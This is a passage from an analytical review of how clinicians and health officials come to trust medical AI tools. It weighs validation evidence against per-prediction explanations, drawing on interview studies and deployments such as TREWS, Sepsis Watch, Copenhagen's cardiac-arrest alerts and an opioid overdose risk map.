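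One doctor wanted to know the software's sensitivity, its specificity, and what standard the researchers had compared it with. Briefings on its performance reassured some of the others. One remembered that the sensitivity was "quite high" and concluded that an X-ray reported as normal was most likely normal. Sensitivity alone can't support that conclusion. She needed to know the share of cleared X-rays that really were normal. In local testing it was 91.3%, so about one in 11 cleared X-rays was not normal.

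According to the published figures, the software had a sensitivity of 93.2% and a specificity of 71.7% in the test, and 76.7% of the X-rays it flagged were truly abnormal. These figures imply that about half of the X-rays in the test were abnormal. With the same mix of patients, the software should flag about 61% of X-rays, but over ten weeks in 2025 it flagged 70% of 587. Either more of the clinic's X-rays were abnormal than in the test, or the software raised more false alarms than the test suggested. Doctors did complain that it tended to "overcall" problems.

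Many doctors assumed that somebody had validated the software thoroughly because their institution had introduced it. Their clinic had tested it locally, but the same assumption would often be wrong elsewhere, because many FDA-authorized devices have no clinical study on the public record. Doctors also felt safe because a radiologist would check the result, so they were trusting that check as well as the software.

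Validation also came up in two smaller interview studies, though participants did not always mean the same thing by it. In *Healthcare Professionals' Perceptions of AI-Assisted Clinical Decision-Making in Jordan*, Abu Assab, Al Bahar and colleagues (2026) found that trust among 22 health professionals depended on local validation, transparency, institutional endorsement and clear accountability. In *Radiology artificial intelligence for prioritized imaging and diagnosis of lung cancer*, Rainey, McFadden and Gill (2026) identified validation as a theme in interviews with six clinicians and seven members of the public in Northern Ireland. One of the two topics under that theme is the need for human oversight. A person checking each output may catch mistakes, but this is a different safeguard from testing the system before anyone uses it.

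### When clinicians want an explanation

The best-known study that supports explaining each prediction is *What Clinicians Want* (Tonekaboni, Joshi and colleagues, 2019), which reports interviews with ten intensive-care and emergency clinicians at a children's hospital in Toronto. The clinicians said that a model's overall accuracy was not enough. They wanted to see which variables had led to a prediction so that they could compare it with their own judgment, and they saw explanations as a way to justify their decisions to patients and colleagues. They would accept a less accurate model if it was clear why it fell short.

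The scenarios probably encouraged these answers. The intensive-care clinicians had to imagine an alarm for imminent cardiac arrest in a patient they had not been worried about. The emergency clinicians imagined a high-risk score for a patient who seemed generally well. In both cases the AI's output contradicted the clinician's judgment, and the heart physician also wanted reasons in that situation.

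Tonekaboni and colleagues also use "explanation" broadly. Clinicians asked for a certainty score with each prediction and for warnings when the model lacked part of a patient's history. Both would help a doctor decide how much weight to give an output, but neither explains why the model produced it. The clinicians had little interest in seeing similar past patients when time was short. They said that sensitivity and specificity mattered when deciding whether to start using a tool, and that whether they kept using it would depend on its success with their own patients.

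Wu, Vera and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Human-Centered AI in Clinical Decision Support*, found more direct evidence that whether people want an explanation depends on whether they disagree with the prediction. They showed 16 HIV-care staff in South Carolina a mock-up of a tool for predicting when treatment would stop controlling the virus. One participant would open the explanation if the tool rated a patient high-risk and the participant did not, but probably wouldn't if they agreed.

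Reading explanations only when she disagrees with the AI is efficient for a doctor, since she has no decision to reconsider when they agree. But she won't read the explanation when she and the AI make the same mistake. And when they disagree, a convincing explanation may still accompany a wrong answer, as it did in several experiments.

Some of the HIV staff also saw explanations as a way to decide what to do next. They could already recognize a high-risk patient from the amount of virus in the blood. If the tool attributed part of the risk to homelessness, one participant said, a social worker could try to find the patient housing. The researchers made the tool's chart with LIME, another feature-attribution method. The chart can't show that housing would help, because an input can be useful for predicting an outcome without causing it. A large bar for homelessness doesn't mean that housing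 the patient would reduce the risk by that amount. Other participants didn't want the detailed weights at all.

In Rahman (2026), *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, seven doctors and seven nurses from Australian intensive care said explanations were most useful in complex or unfamiliar cases, for junior staff, and when a tool was new. With experience, they expected to rely more on whether the tool's predictions had been right. Nine said evidence was needed that the tool was useful in practice, and one said a demonstration in a similar hospital would build trust faster.

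The participants also looked at two patients for whom different methods had explained the same alert differently. In one case, none of the three factors from one method matched the vital sign that had triggered the alert. This did not worry them much. Six said they would trust accurate predictions more than accurate explanations, and a senior nurse would take an alert seriously even if the explanation was "not that great". But the alerts were correct for both patients, so the study can't show how they would react to a good explanation of a false alarm.

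In the dermatology experiment described earlier, medical students deferred to wrong advice more than experienced physicians did. So if junior staff do want explanations most, hospitals that meet this demand may be giving explanations mainly to the people least able to spot a bad one.

The highest figure in favor of explanations comes from *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support* (Darla, Miltz and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 57 intensive-care and emergency staff at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta. Everyone rated transparency as important or very important, and 79% agreed that "understanding AI outputs increases trust", but only 47% agreed that AI provides reliable insights. Darla and colleagues interpret the gap as a sign that trust depends more on transparency than on assumed reliability.

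The figures don't really support that interpretation. The first statement is about what would raise trust, and the second is about how well respondents think AI works now. A doctor who doubts that AI is reliable might want better validation just as much as explanations, but the published results include no comparable statement about testing. A doctor who knows that a score is well calibrated also "understands" it quite well, even without an explanation.

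The same researchers showed 11 clinicians mock alerts suggesting a different intravenous fluid. Seven preferred a longer alert that gave the rationale and a link to the supporting research, and two wanted a short alert with a link. Because the longer alert combined an explanation with evidence from a study, the preference for it doesn't show whether clinicians valued the explanation or the evidence. It does suggest that they would like both, and would like to read the details when they have time.

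### Trusting a tool that agrees

Rai, Hurley and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 clinicians, 20 developers, 20 adolescents and 20 caregivers about tools that use phones and wearable sensors to infer a person's mental state. Their paper, *Stakeholder Criteria for Trust in Artificial Intelligence–Based Computer Perception Tools*, lists "demonstrable rigor" and explainability among five conditions for trust. By rigor they mean representative training data and validation in real conditions. The next table shows how many of the clinicians raised some of the main themes.

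| What would make an output trustworthy | Clinicians, out of 20 |
|---|---|
| It agrees with other sources they trust | 8 |
| Evidence of accuracy and robust validation | 7 |
| It agrees with their own beliefs and experience | 6 |
| Clear criteria for how the tool classifies patients | 6 |
| Representative and well-documented training data | 5 |
| They can see which variables contributed | 1 |

Discussing the answers about agreement, Rai and colleagues warn that people who trust a tool because it confirms what they already believe may give it too much credit when it shares their mistakes. They may also trust the tool because a respected colleague or institution does, even if that colleague or institution has never tested it.

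Clinicians in the other studies also judged tools by how well they matched the clinicians' own thinking. Twelve of Rahman's 14 participants said that a tool would gain their trust if it fit their own reasoning, and the doctors in Singapore became more confident when the software matched their readings. One intensive-care clinician in Sivaraman's study could imagine being convinced by a tool that agreed with their decisions 95% of the time. Such a tool might save work, but it could do little to improve decisions. If the clinician is right 75% of the time, a tool that agrees in 95% of cases can't be right more than 80% of the time.

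Agreement is still some evidence of accuracy. The clinician described earlier, who is right 75% of the time when choosing between two answers, would agree with an AI that is right 85% of the time in 67.5% of cases, and with one that is right 60% of the time in 55%, if her errors are independent of the AI's. Over a few hundred patients she could tell the two apart. But an AI that had learned to copy her would agree with her every time, so she would probably trust it most, even though it would be right only 75% of the time.

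Clinicians are safer comparing the AI with something other than their own opinion. The doctors in Singapore could do this because they eventually saw a radiologist's report on every X-ray. One of the HIV clinicians asked to use the tool alongside normal practice for a period, which would provide a similar check if someone recorded what later happened to the patients.

### How far to rely on the answers

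Few of these clinicians had used the kind of tool they were discussing.

| Study | Clinicians | What they were judging |
|---|---|---|
| Tonekaboni and colleagues | 10 | Two imagined tools |
| Kostick-Quenet and colleagues | 20 | A calculator still in development |
| Sivaraman and colleagues | 24 | A working model's advice on past patients |
| Rai and colleagues | 20 | A type of technology, mostly not yet in clinical use |
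| Darla and colleagues | 57 surveyed, 11 interviewed | AI in general, and mock alerts |
| Wu and colleagues | 16 | A mock-up with illustrative risk levels |
| Rahman | 14 | A prototype with correct alerts for two patients |
| Kuang and colleagues | 20 | Software they had used at work |

The samples are small and probably unrepresentative. Tonekaboni and colleagues chose clinicians who already knew about machine-learning tools, and Rahman's team began with its own clinical collaborators. Darla and colleagues could not calculate a response rate. In Singapore, a physician from the research team interviewed participants at their workplace, and the doctor who oversaw the AI program sat in on the first two sessions, which may have discouraged criticism.

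Interview counts depend on what the questions bring to mind. Only one of the 20 clinicians in Rai's study asked to see which variables contributed to an output, but the other 19 wouldn't necessarily refuse the information. Clinicians think about reasons when asked about an AI that contradicts them, and about accuracy when asked about a calculator that nobody has tested.

None of these studies made clinicians give up one kind of information to get the other, and people can agree that transparency is important without making that choice. Bracic and colleagues' method of offering people pairs of imaginary clinic visits could be adapted to test the trade-off. Clinicians could choose between a tool that researchers had tested at several similar hospitals but that gave no reasons, and one that explained every output but that only its developer had tested.

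Even a well-designed survey would measure preferences, which are weak evidence of what people do. Wu and colleagues' participants rated the statement "this system is trustworthy" 3.88 out of 5 on average. The researchers had told them that the risk levels on the screen were illustrations and that no model was running. Participants had seen an attractive, easy-to-use interface but no predictions they could judge, so their ratings could not have reflected how often the tool was right.

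Darla and colleagues see a similar problem in their own results, which they call the "preference-effectiveness paradox". Ten of their 11 interviewees preferred an alert that let them accept or reject a change of fluid over one that made the change automatically unless they canceled it. Clinicians understandably want that control, but in a busy unit they may overlook an alert that does nothing until they respond.

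## What happened where systems were put into use

Most of the clinicians in those interviews were judging tools they had never used. Once a hospital uses a system daily, researchers can compare what staff think of it with records of what staff did, and occasionally with what happened to patients.

### TREWS

A team at Johns Hopkins University built the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), a sepsis alert, using five years of records from three hospitals. For *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* (2022), Henry, Kornfield and colleagues interviewed 13 physicians and seven nurses who had used TREWS for at least six months at a 285-bed community hospital. Some of the researchers had helped develop the system, so the interviewees may have held back some criticism.

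Before the launch, the team met staff to explain how it had developed and validated the TREWS alert, and looked for clinicians who would champion it. When an alert appears, the doctor can open a page that lists the patient's measurements, with stars beside the most important ones. The software chooses these by replacing each value with the population average and checking how much the predicted risk changes. TREWS users therefore had both validation information and a simple feature attribution.

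The clinicians seem to have made little use of the attribution. They did not think knowing the logic behind one alert would change their decisions, and they had little time to explore features like the stars. None of them fully understood the model, and some wrongly believed it compared measurements with fixed thresholds, as the hospital's previous alert had done. They trusted TREWS because they had watched it work on different kinds of patients, a colleague or department head had recommended it, or they had seen how the team tested it. One emergency physician wanted to know which patients the team had validated it on and whether they were similar to the physician's own.

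Doctors could also check the alerts at the bedside. After early feedback from clinicians, the developers changed TREWS to send an alert only after a sign of organ dysfunction appeared, so there was usually something doctors could check. Acting on an earlier alert would require more trust. When interviewers asked clinicians what would persuade them to act before symptoms appeared, their suggestions included two kinds of evidence about how often the tool is right, a clinical trial and the experience of dismissing alerts for patients who turned out to have sepsis.

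Over two years at five hospitals, staff evaluated 89% of 31,591 TREWS alerts, and 73% within three hours. Henry and colleagues write that users of most systems respond to between 6% and 45% of alerts. At one health system, staff acknowledged only 13% of the Epic Sepsis Model's alerts in 2023, according to *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*. But TREWS users can evaluate an alert by confirming sepsis, dismissing the alert or pausing it, so the 89% measures how often staff attended to alerts rather than how often they agreed with them. Staff confirmed sepsis in only 38% of the alerts they evaluated. To judge whether they relied on TREWS appropriately, we would also need to know how many of the patients whose alerts they dismissed had sepsis.

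The outcome figures are encouraging but hard to interpret. *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism* cites a study of 6,877 patients with sepsis at the five hospitals. After statistical adjustment, mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower (uncertainty range 1.7 to 5.1) when a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours. *The Potential of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Prognosis of Sepsis* also reports that TREWS got antibiotics to patients 1.85 hours sooner.

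However, the mortality study compared quick responses to alerts with slow or missing ones, not hospitals with and without TREWS. Nobody randomized the responses, although some later articles call the study a trial. Doctors probably confirm an alert fastest when the signs of sepsis are clear. If patients with unclear signs are more likely to die regardless of treatment, quick confirmation will be associated with lower mortality even if the alert saves nobody. Statistical adjustment can correct only for differences that the researchers measured.

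The results may also not carry over to other hospitals. *Transportability and Implementation Challenges of Early Warning Scores for Septic Shock* (Niemantsverdriet, Varkila and colleagues, 2022) describes an attempt to move TREWScore, the forerunner of TREWS, to a Dutch intensive care unit. The difficulties involved the type of patient, the measurements the score needs, and the definition of the outcome.

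### Sepsis Watch

Duke's sepsis model, which the Model Facts label describes, went into use at Duke University Hospital as Sepsis Watch. An app showed every emergency patient as a colored card, from yellow for low risk to black for patients who already met the criteria for sepsis. Specialist nurses watched the cards from elsewhere in the hospital, read the records of high-risk patients, and phoned the emergency physician.

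*Integrating a Machine Learning System Into Clinical Workflows* (Sandhu, 2020) draws on interviews with eight of these nurses and seven emergency physicians, starting four months after the launch. Duke had told both groups how the model's overall performance compared with other methods, and had shown them past patients whose sepsis the model could have detected hours before doctors diagnosed it. The app gave no reasons for a patient's risk level.

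The nurses thought the model was accurate, but the physicians trusted it less. One reason may be that they learned about different patients. A nurse mentioned patients who had appeared on Sepsis Watch and then arrived in her unit with sepsis. A physician mentioned at least two patients who had gone to intensive care without any call from Sepsis Watch, and several false alarms.

Even without this bias, one person's experience is weak evidence. Suppose 38% of one tool's alerts are correct and 20% of another's, which is roughly how TREWS compares with rule-based alerts like the one it replaced. One in five doctors who have seen ten alerts from the better tool will have seen two or fewer correct ones, while about one in three who have seen ten from the worse tool will have seen at least three. A department that pooled 100 alerts from each could tell the tools apart fairly reliably. A colleague's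 recommendation is therefore stronger evidence if the colleague has seen such a count.

Some physicians complained about the usefulness of the alerts rather than their accuracy. One said that ordering blood cultures reliably produced a call from Sepsis Watch an hour later. Such a call may be correct, but the physician learns only what she already suspected. Several physicians asked for feedback on patients whose sepsis they had missed and the model had detected. From those cases they could learn what the model adds to their own judgment, which they can't learn from an overall performance figure.

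Physicians also wanted reasons, and sometimes asked a nurse why a patient who didn't look septic had a high risk. The nurse couldn't tell them. Some nurses began their calls by going through what they had found in the patient's record, such as a cough and the tests already ordered. These findings gave the physician reasons to consider sepsis, but not necessarily the model's reasons. Nurses sometimes put off calling until the record contained more information, even though the model predicted sepsis well within the first hour. Waiting until they had something to tell the physician may have used up some of the time gained by using the model.

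Physicians in Sandhu's study reported that even when they distrusted an output, they watched the patient more closely or ordered tests sooner. Sandhu did not measure patient outcomes.

### The Copenhagen emergency line

In Copenhagen, software analyzes calls to the emergency number, 112, and warns the dispatcher when someone's heart may have stopped. The dispatcher can then tell the caller how to do chest compressions until the ambulance arrives. The warning appears prominently on the dispatcher's screen, without reasons or a confidence level.

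The developers first tested the model on recorded calls, where it had a sensitivity of 84.1% and a specificity of 97.3%. *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues, 2021) reports that its performance hardly changed when it was then run on 169,049 live calls, 1,110 of which concerned a confirmed cardiac arrest.

| | Dispatchers | Model |
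|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 77.5% | 85.0% |
| Specificity | 99.6% | 97.4% |
| Share of suspected arrests that were real | 55.8% | 17.8% |

The model did as well in live use as it had in the laboratory, which is unusually good evidence of accuracy. Blomberg and colleagues then ran a randomized trial to test whether the alerts helped. Each time the model flagged a possible cardiac arrest, the call was randomly assigned to have the alert shown to the dispatcher or withheld. Dispatchers recognized 93.1% of 318 confirmed arrests when they saw the alert and 90.5% of 336 when they did not, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They started instructions for chest compressions about equally often, in 64.8% of calls with the alert and 61.9% without it.

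The trial was too small to rule out a useful effect. A standard calculation from these figures gives a range from about two percentage points worse with the alert to seven points better. The researchers had planned for a 10-point improvement, which turned out to be impossible because dispatchers who saw no alert missed only 9.5% of the arrests. Dispatchers' overall sensitivity was lower, at 77.5%, but the trial included only arrests that the model had detected, and dispatchers would recognize most of those without help. The researchers also excluded some kinds of call, which may explain part of the difference. A model that is more sensitive than its users can still add little if it tends to miss the same cases they do.

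The timing is clearer evidence that the alerts changed little. On average, the alert appeared 20 seconds before the dispatcher recognized the arrest, but dispatchers took about 1.7 minutes to recognize it whether or not they saw the alert.

*To explain or not to explain?* (Amann, Vetter and colleagues, 2022) reports that the dispatchers knew how well the model had performed but rarely acted adequately on its alerts. This counts against the Validation View as a prediction about behavior, but not as a claim about what is justified. Blomberg and colleagues regret not giving dispatchers more training, so the trial doesn't show what a thorough briefing could achieve.

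The dispatchers may also have had a reasonable basis for ignoring the alerts. In the trial, 4,283 alerts were false, and dispatchers had given 1,519 of those calls less than the full cardiac arrest response. They failed to recognize 54 real arrests for which the model had produced an alert, whether or not dispatchers were shown it. So when the model flagged an arrest and the dispatcher did not suspect one, the dispatcher was right in roughly 1,519 of 1,573 cases, or 97%.

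But missing a cardiac arrest is more serious than responding to a false alarm. A patient whose heart has stopped is unlikely to survive 15 minutes without chest compressions, while a false alarm sends out an ambulance unnecessarily and may delay help for someone else. If dispatchers had acted on every alert, they would have made about 28 unnecessary emergency responses for each extra arrest recognized, and sent out 2.7% more ambulances with lights and sirens. If the emergency service thinks this is worthwhile, it needs to tell dispatchers that most alerts they doubt will be false and that they should act on them anyway. Dispatchers could not have worked that out from being told that the model was more sensitive than they were.

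### Whether explanations would have helped the dispatchers

In a series of workshops, Amann and colleagues, including Holm and two of the trial's researchers, compared two possible futures for the Copenhagen system.

If the system remains a black box, only excellent results from randomized trials can justify its wide use. But dispatchers who don't yet trust the system may ignore its alerts during a trial, which is the chicken-and-egg problem that Sivaraman and colleagues described. Amann and colleagues suggest a training course for dispatchers that covers all the evidence so far, what the performance measures mean in practice, and how to respond to an alert. They also suggest testing the system on the full range of Danish accents and dialects, and having it withhold a prediction when it cannot recognize the caller's speech well enough.

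In the second future, the system highlights the words that contributed most to an alert. A dispatcher might notice that a remark she had dismissed early in the call had become important, or that the model was reacting to something irrelevant. Amann and colleagues think this would help her judge the alert. Without the highlighting, they argue, she can only obey or ignore the system, so it doesn't really support her decision. They suggest that patients might do better if the dispatcher had no part in the decision, because the model is much better at detecting arrests than she is.

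That suggestion gives too little weight to the model's false alarms. Highlighting words could plausibly help, but nobody has tested it on this system. It would help only if the highlights looked different for the 54 real arrests and the 1,519 false alarms, and if a dispatcher could spot the difference within seconds. Under the protocol, dispatchers respond to an alert by asking the caller again whether the patient is conscious and breathing. This is a better check because the answer is new information about the patient, while the highlighted words come from a conversation the dispatcher has already heard.

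Amann and colleagues want developers to validate the explanations as well as the predictions, and they oppose any law that would require explanations for every system. Hildt (2025), in *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?*, points out that no empirical study has investigated why the dispatchers did not act on the alerts. Poor training, lack of trust, alerts that gave no reasons, and the number of false alarms are all plausible causes. Blomberg and colleagues recommend reducing the false alarms.

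### Videos of infants

A Norwegian project is the best example of clinicians wanting and using information about each case. Researchers in Trondheim trained a model to predict cerebral palsy, a lifelong disorder of movement, from three-minute videos of infants. Doctors usually can't diagnose the condition confidently until a child is one to two years old, but treatment works better if it starts before six months. Sporsem, Finserås and colleagues (*What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?*, 2026) followed the developers for 18 months as they tried the model with three clinicians and nine infants.

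The developers expected clinicians to demand technical explanations, and had already struggled to produce meaningful ones with attribution methods. Asking the clinicians what they wanted didn't help, because they found it hard to imagine using such a system. So the developers showed them predictions without explanations and waited for questions. The model gave the first infant a 1% risk, and the clinicians agreed and asked nothing. It gave the second infant the same risk, but this time the clinicians were slightly worried. One of them, whom the researchers call Hanne, asked to see what the model had seen in the video.

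The developers then watched the clinicians settle a disagreement. One clinician replayed a ten-second stretch of video until the other two saw what she had seen. The developers copied this by adding a graph of the model's predicted risk for each five-second window. When the graph rose near the end of the third infant's video, Hanne and a colleague replayed that part and noticed a clenched fist, which can be a sign of cerebral palsy but usually means nothing by itself.

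The eighth infant was the only real test of how the clinicians would handle a disagreement with the model. The model gave a risk of 76%, while the clinicians thought the risk was low. Hanne's first thought was "what did I miss?" She watched the video again and assessed the infant's movements further, and the infant "did not do very well" on that assessment. The clinicians still saw no clear signs of cerebral palsy, but decided to watch the child more closely. This seems a sensible response to an output that might be wrong, but it was possible because they had time and a recording to go back to, which a dispatcher on an emergency call does not have.

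The graph leaves the same interpretability gap as a heat map. The clinicians saw a clenched fist in the highlighted seconds, but the model may have responded to something else. Sporsem and colleagues warn that such a graph can create an "illusion of understanding", in which clinicians believe the system reasons as they do and give its output too much weight. They also worry that clinicians who disagree with the system will assume they missed something themselves, as Hanne first did.

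The study shows that the clinicians found the graph useful, but it does not show that the graph improved their judgment. Sporsem and colleagues do not report which infants turned out to have cerebral palsy. About nine in ten infants in the screening program do not have it, so a model that rated every infant as low-risk would also have agreed with the clinicians most of the time. The developers could show a prediction only after the clinicians had decided on treatment, which protected the infants but limited what the study could measure. The graph was the first thing that worked for the clinicians, but they never compared it with a finished attribution display, so it may not be the best option.

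### Clinicians who take part in the validation

Hanne and her colleagues influenced the display, but clinicians can also help decide how to test a model. In *If You're Going to Trust the Machine*, Winter and Carusi studied the development of three AI tools for the early diagnosis of pulmonary hypertension (high blood pressure in the arteries of the lungs). They interviewed seven clinicians and AI researchers, according to *I don't think people are ready to trust these algorithms* (Hallowell, Badger and colleagues, 2022).

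Winter and Carusi argue that validation takes place throughout development and includes choosing the labels for the training cases, the variables, and the standard against which to compare the model. Clinicians who help make those choices can question the results, because they know what the model was supposed to match and where its developers had to compromise. Clinicians who receive only the final figures may be unable to interpret them and risk what Winter and Carusi call "blind trust". The dispute over Epic's first sepsis model supports this, since the model's AUROC meant little to a doctor who didn't know how Epic had defined sepsis. According to research that Winter and Carusi cite, the Sepsis Watch team at Duke had to work out its own criteria because it found existing definitions of sepsis inadequate for real-time prediction.

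Relying on participation has drawbacks. People who help build a tool want it to succeed, so they may trust it more than they should. Most users will not have taken part, because their hospitals bought the tool after its labels were chosen. Developers could still write down the choices they made and the alternatives they rejected. This would give later users some of what the participants learned, though probably not the same confidence in questioning the tool.

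Clinicians who don't take part in validating a system can only judge the people who did. Hallowell and colleagues interviewed 20 people who design or work with software that recognizes rare diseases from photographs of faces. The interviewees said that clinicians would need to trust the developers as well as the technology's accuracy. None of the three tools that Winter and Carusi studied was in clinical use, so their argument is about how trust forms, not whether it leads to better decisions.

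### What else came with the software

TREWS and the Copenhagen system differed in too many ways for a comparison to show which differences led to their different results.

| | TREWS | Sepsis Watch | Copenhagen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information about testing | Meetings on development and validation | Overall performance and examples of past patients | Dispatchers knew the results but had little training |
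| Information about each case | Starred measurements | Risk level, and a call from a nurse | An alert only |
| Alerts that were right | 38% of those evaluated, as judged by staff | Not reported by Sandhu | 17.8% |
| Time to check | Often hours | Often hours | Seconds to minutes |
| Other support | Champions, continuing help, adjustable alerts | Dedicated nurses | A protocol for responding |
| Response | Staff evaluated 89% of alerts | Nurses positive, physicians less so | No clear improvement in recognition |

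The number of false alarms and the time available to check an alert may have mattered more than explanations or knowing that the system had been validated. Only TREWS gave explanations, and its clinicians said they had little time to explore the feature-importance display and did not think such reasons would change their decisions. There were briefings on TREWS, but the Copenhagen dispatchers also knew that their system had tested well. The design of the screen matters too, since the TREWS page asks doctors to record an evaluation.

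*When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* compares TREWS with the Epic Sepsis Model and suggests that involving clinicians in the design was a major reason for TREWS's better results. It also acknowledges that the systems differ in their training data, the outcome they predict, where hospitals used them and how much support staff had. Henry and colleagues say that working with the developers may have made clinicians more receptive, and that clinicians are rarely involved in this way.

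The two groups at Duke are a slightly better comparison, because they used the same model in the same hospital and neither saw explanations. The nurses received extensive in-person training and data on the program's success, while the physicians heard about the program in faculty meetings and by email. The nurses ended up with more trust, which would be expected if evidence of performance builds trust. But other differences could also explain this. The nurses were proud of their new role, and three of the eight had helped develop the program, compared with one of the seven physicians. The nurses also weren't being interrupted by phone calls, as the physicians were.

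Staff may also adopt AI for reasons that have little to do with evidence or explanations. *Collaborating with artificial intelligence in healthcare* (2026), an ethnographic study of hospitals in seven countries, found that professionals' belief that AI is unstoppable helps it spread, despite frequent errors and frustrations. If so, a hospital could record high adoption of a tool that its staff don't understand and have no good reason to trust.

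A hospital that introduces a tool one ward at a time could separate some of these influences with a version of the four-group trial described earlier. Every ward would get the same software and training, and the validation figures could be monthly local results, including cases staff missed and the tool caught. The hospital would also have to follow up patients whose alerts staff dismissed.

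## Studies with public-health officials

A doctor uses a prediction to decide about one patient, while a health official uses one to decide which towns get more outreach workers or whether to order more tests. The official usually also has to persuade other agencies and the public to go along. In an emergency, a governor with no training in public health may make the decision instead. Campbell (2026) argues in *Integrating AI Into Governmental Public Health Decision Making* that black-box models make it hard for officials and voters to understand how a decision was made. This could weaken support for measures that depend on public cooperation, such as social distancing.

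Performance figures are in one respect more useful to health officials than to doctors. A doctor needs to know whether a prediction is right for one patient, which an average can't show, but an official who sends supplies to 20 neighborhoods can accept a few mistakes if most of the 20 are good choices. Statewide figures are less useful to an official responsible for a single county, because a model that works well across the state may work badly there.

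### An overdose map for three health departments

Sivaraman, Kwak and colleagues (2025), in *Static Algorithm, Evolving Epidemic*, showed a working system called Rx RiskMap to 11 officials from three county health departments in Pennsylvania. Sivaraman also led the study of intensive-care clinicians described earlier. The system uses the state's record of prescriptions for controlled drugs to estimate each patient's risk of dying from an opioid overdose within six months. Its developers started with 222 variables and kept 20, including opioid dose, age and gender. They validated the model on 2.2 million people, 879 of whom died, and found an AUROC of 0.861. The model's scores tracked death rates better than the warning signs the state already used, such as a high opioid dose.

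Rx RiskMap averaged the patients' scores by ZIP code or county and colored a map accordingly, with a slider for moving from week to week. For each area, one chart showed the average SHAP score of each variable, and another listed the variables that had changed most since the previous week.

The officials could try the system before discussing it in focus groups of 30 to 45 minutes. They liked the map, and one said it brought "more value than anything we have" from the prescription data. Another said the score only highlighted areas the department already knew about. Many considered how they would use the map to convince others. One wondered how to give regional leaders an "elevator pitch" based on a score that needed explaining.

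Officials therefore wanted something to compare the score with. One said that 12.2 means little by itself, but a fall from 12.2 to 11.8 shows that things are improving. Another wanted to compare each ZIP code with the county average, because the whole county was well above the state average. A third suggested setting a threshold and agreeing on what to do when a score reaches it. These requests were about what a number means for a decision, not about the reasons behind a prediction or evidence that predictions are usually right.

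### Why the explanations confused the officials

Officials in all three departments found the SHAP chart interesting, but they expected it to show what was driving the score up or down. One saw that the biggest factor seemed to be improving and asked, "then why isn't the risk score going down?" Another noticed that opioid dose, which should raise overdose risk, had a negative score in some areas.

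SHAP scores show how a prediction differs from the average prediction, not how it has changed since the previous week. If opioid doses add 0.4 to an area's score this week and a fall in overlapping prescriptions subtracts 0.4, the score stays the same even though its biggest factor has changed.

Averaging over patients causes a second problem. Suppose 900 patients in a ZIP code take 20 units of opioids a day and have a risk of 2 deaths per 10,000, while another 100 take 120 units and have a risk of 32 per 10,000. The average dose is 30 units and the average risk is 5 per 10,000. If the first group's doses rise to 30 units, and the model assigns the same risk to all doses below 50 units, the average dose rises by 30% and the average risk doesn't change. The official correctly sees a large change in an important variable and no change in the score.

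The negative score for dose may also have a simple cause. If patients in an area take lower doses than average, a model in which higher doses raise the predicted risk will give dose a negative score there. Sivaraman and colleagues suggest another possibility, that prescribers already watch patients on high doses closely, so fewer of them die.

The same official who asked why the score wasn't falling also asked, "what do we need to do to make it change?" This is a question about causes, which neither a better chart nor a better AUROC would answer. *Toward World Models for Epidemiology* (2026) points out that a model can predict well in the short term while relying on wrong assumptions about how an epidemic works. Such a model may fail when it is used to predict what a new policy would do. Among 15 experts whom Morgenstern, Rosella and colleagues (2021) interviewed for *AI's gonna have an impact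 on everything in society*, some thought finding causes was AI's greatest potential, while others expected it to discover no new risk factors.

### Whether validation would be an easier path to trust

Sivaraman and colleagues recommend designing explanations so that changes in the score match changes in the explanation. They also suggest that "credible validation results for a model may be an easier path to trust" than assessing each prediction. They reason that an official who uses the score to justify a decision has to vouch for its accuracy. This is plausible, because a county leader can understand a test result without learning what 20 variables mean, and the official can give the same answer to everyone who asks.

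However, this is an interpretation of the focus groups, not a result. All the officials saw the same dashboard, so the study can't show whether validation figures would have built more trust than the unsuccessful SHAP chart.

The two papers cited for the suggestion don't settle it either. In Sivaraman's earlier study, some clinicians wanted evidence that the tool worked, but the researchers did not test the effect of providing it. In the analysis of the Copenhagen emergency line by Amann and colleagues, dispatchers who knew the model's results still rarely acted adequately on its alerts. Sivaraman and colleagues also write that explanations may help some experts less than "the simple knowledge" that a system has been rigorously validated for their use. They cite Amann and colleagues again for this claim, and the viewpoint by Ghassemi and colleagues. Both papers argue about what clinicians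 should have, but neither measured which kind of information helps them more.

The officials would also have needed a different validation result, because the AUROC of 0.861 describes how well the model ranks patients, not how well the map ranks areas. If every ZIP code had the same mix of high-risk and low-risk patients, the model could still have the same AUROC, but the map would be useless. A more relevant test would count how many of the next six months' overdose deaths occurred in the areas with the highest scores.

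Calibration matters here too, because Rx RiskMap presented its scores as expected deaths per 10,000 people. In the group used to build and first test the model, about 12 in every 10,000 people died within six months, compared with about 4 in the validation group. The difference may come from how the researchers put the groups together. But if the scores reflect the first group's death rate, they are about three times too high for the validation group.

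### When the epidemic changes

The officials' most serious doubt was about the data. When the developers began, prescription opioids were a leading cause of overdose deaths in Pennsylvania. Since then, deaths have shifted toward illegal fentanyl and mixtures of opioids and stimulants. "People aren't dying for the same reason as they were 5-10 years ago," one official said. Another pointed out that people with no prescriptions, who are missing from the data, may be at greater risk.

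The validation also left out the people these officials most wanted to reach, because the researchers tested the model only on people with prescriptions. Even a perfect AUROC would not show how well the model works for them. Sivaraman and colleagues note that prescription records still correlate well with overdose deaths overall, including those not caused by prescription drugs. The map may therefore still identify the right neighborhoods, but someone would have to check it against recent overdose deaths of all kinds.

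The shift to illegal drugs could also make the score misleading as a measure of progress. In the invented ZIP code, suppose 20 of the 100 high-dose patients stop filling prescriptions and eventually drop out of the data. The average risk falls by 11%, from 5 to about 4.4. Sivaraman and colleagues suggest that departments might define success as a target percentage fall in the score. With a target of 10%, this would count as a success, even if the 20 people had switched to fentanyl and were in more danger than before. The caption on the dashboard's chart of weekly changes separated patients who had left the data from those whose prescriptions had changed, which would help an official who read it.

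The SHAP chart could not have revealed the missing people. The officials recognized the problem because they knew how drug use in their counties had changed and where the data came from, which Kostick-Quenet and colleagues call source explainability.

### A forecast tested by place

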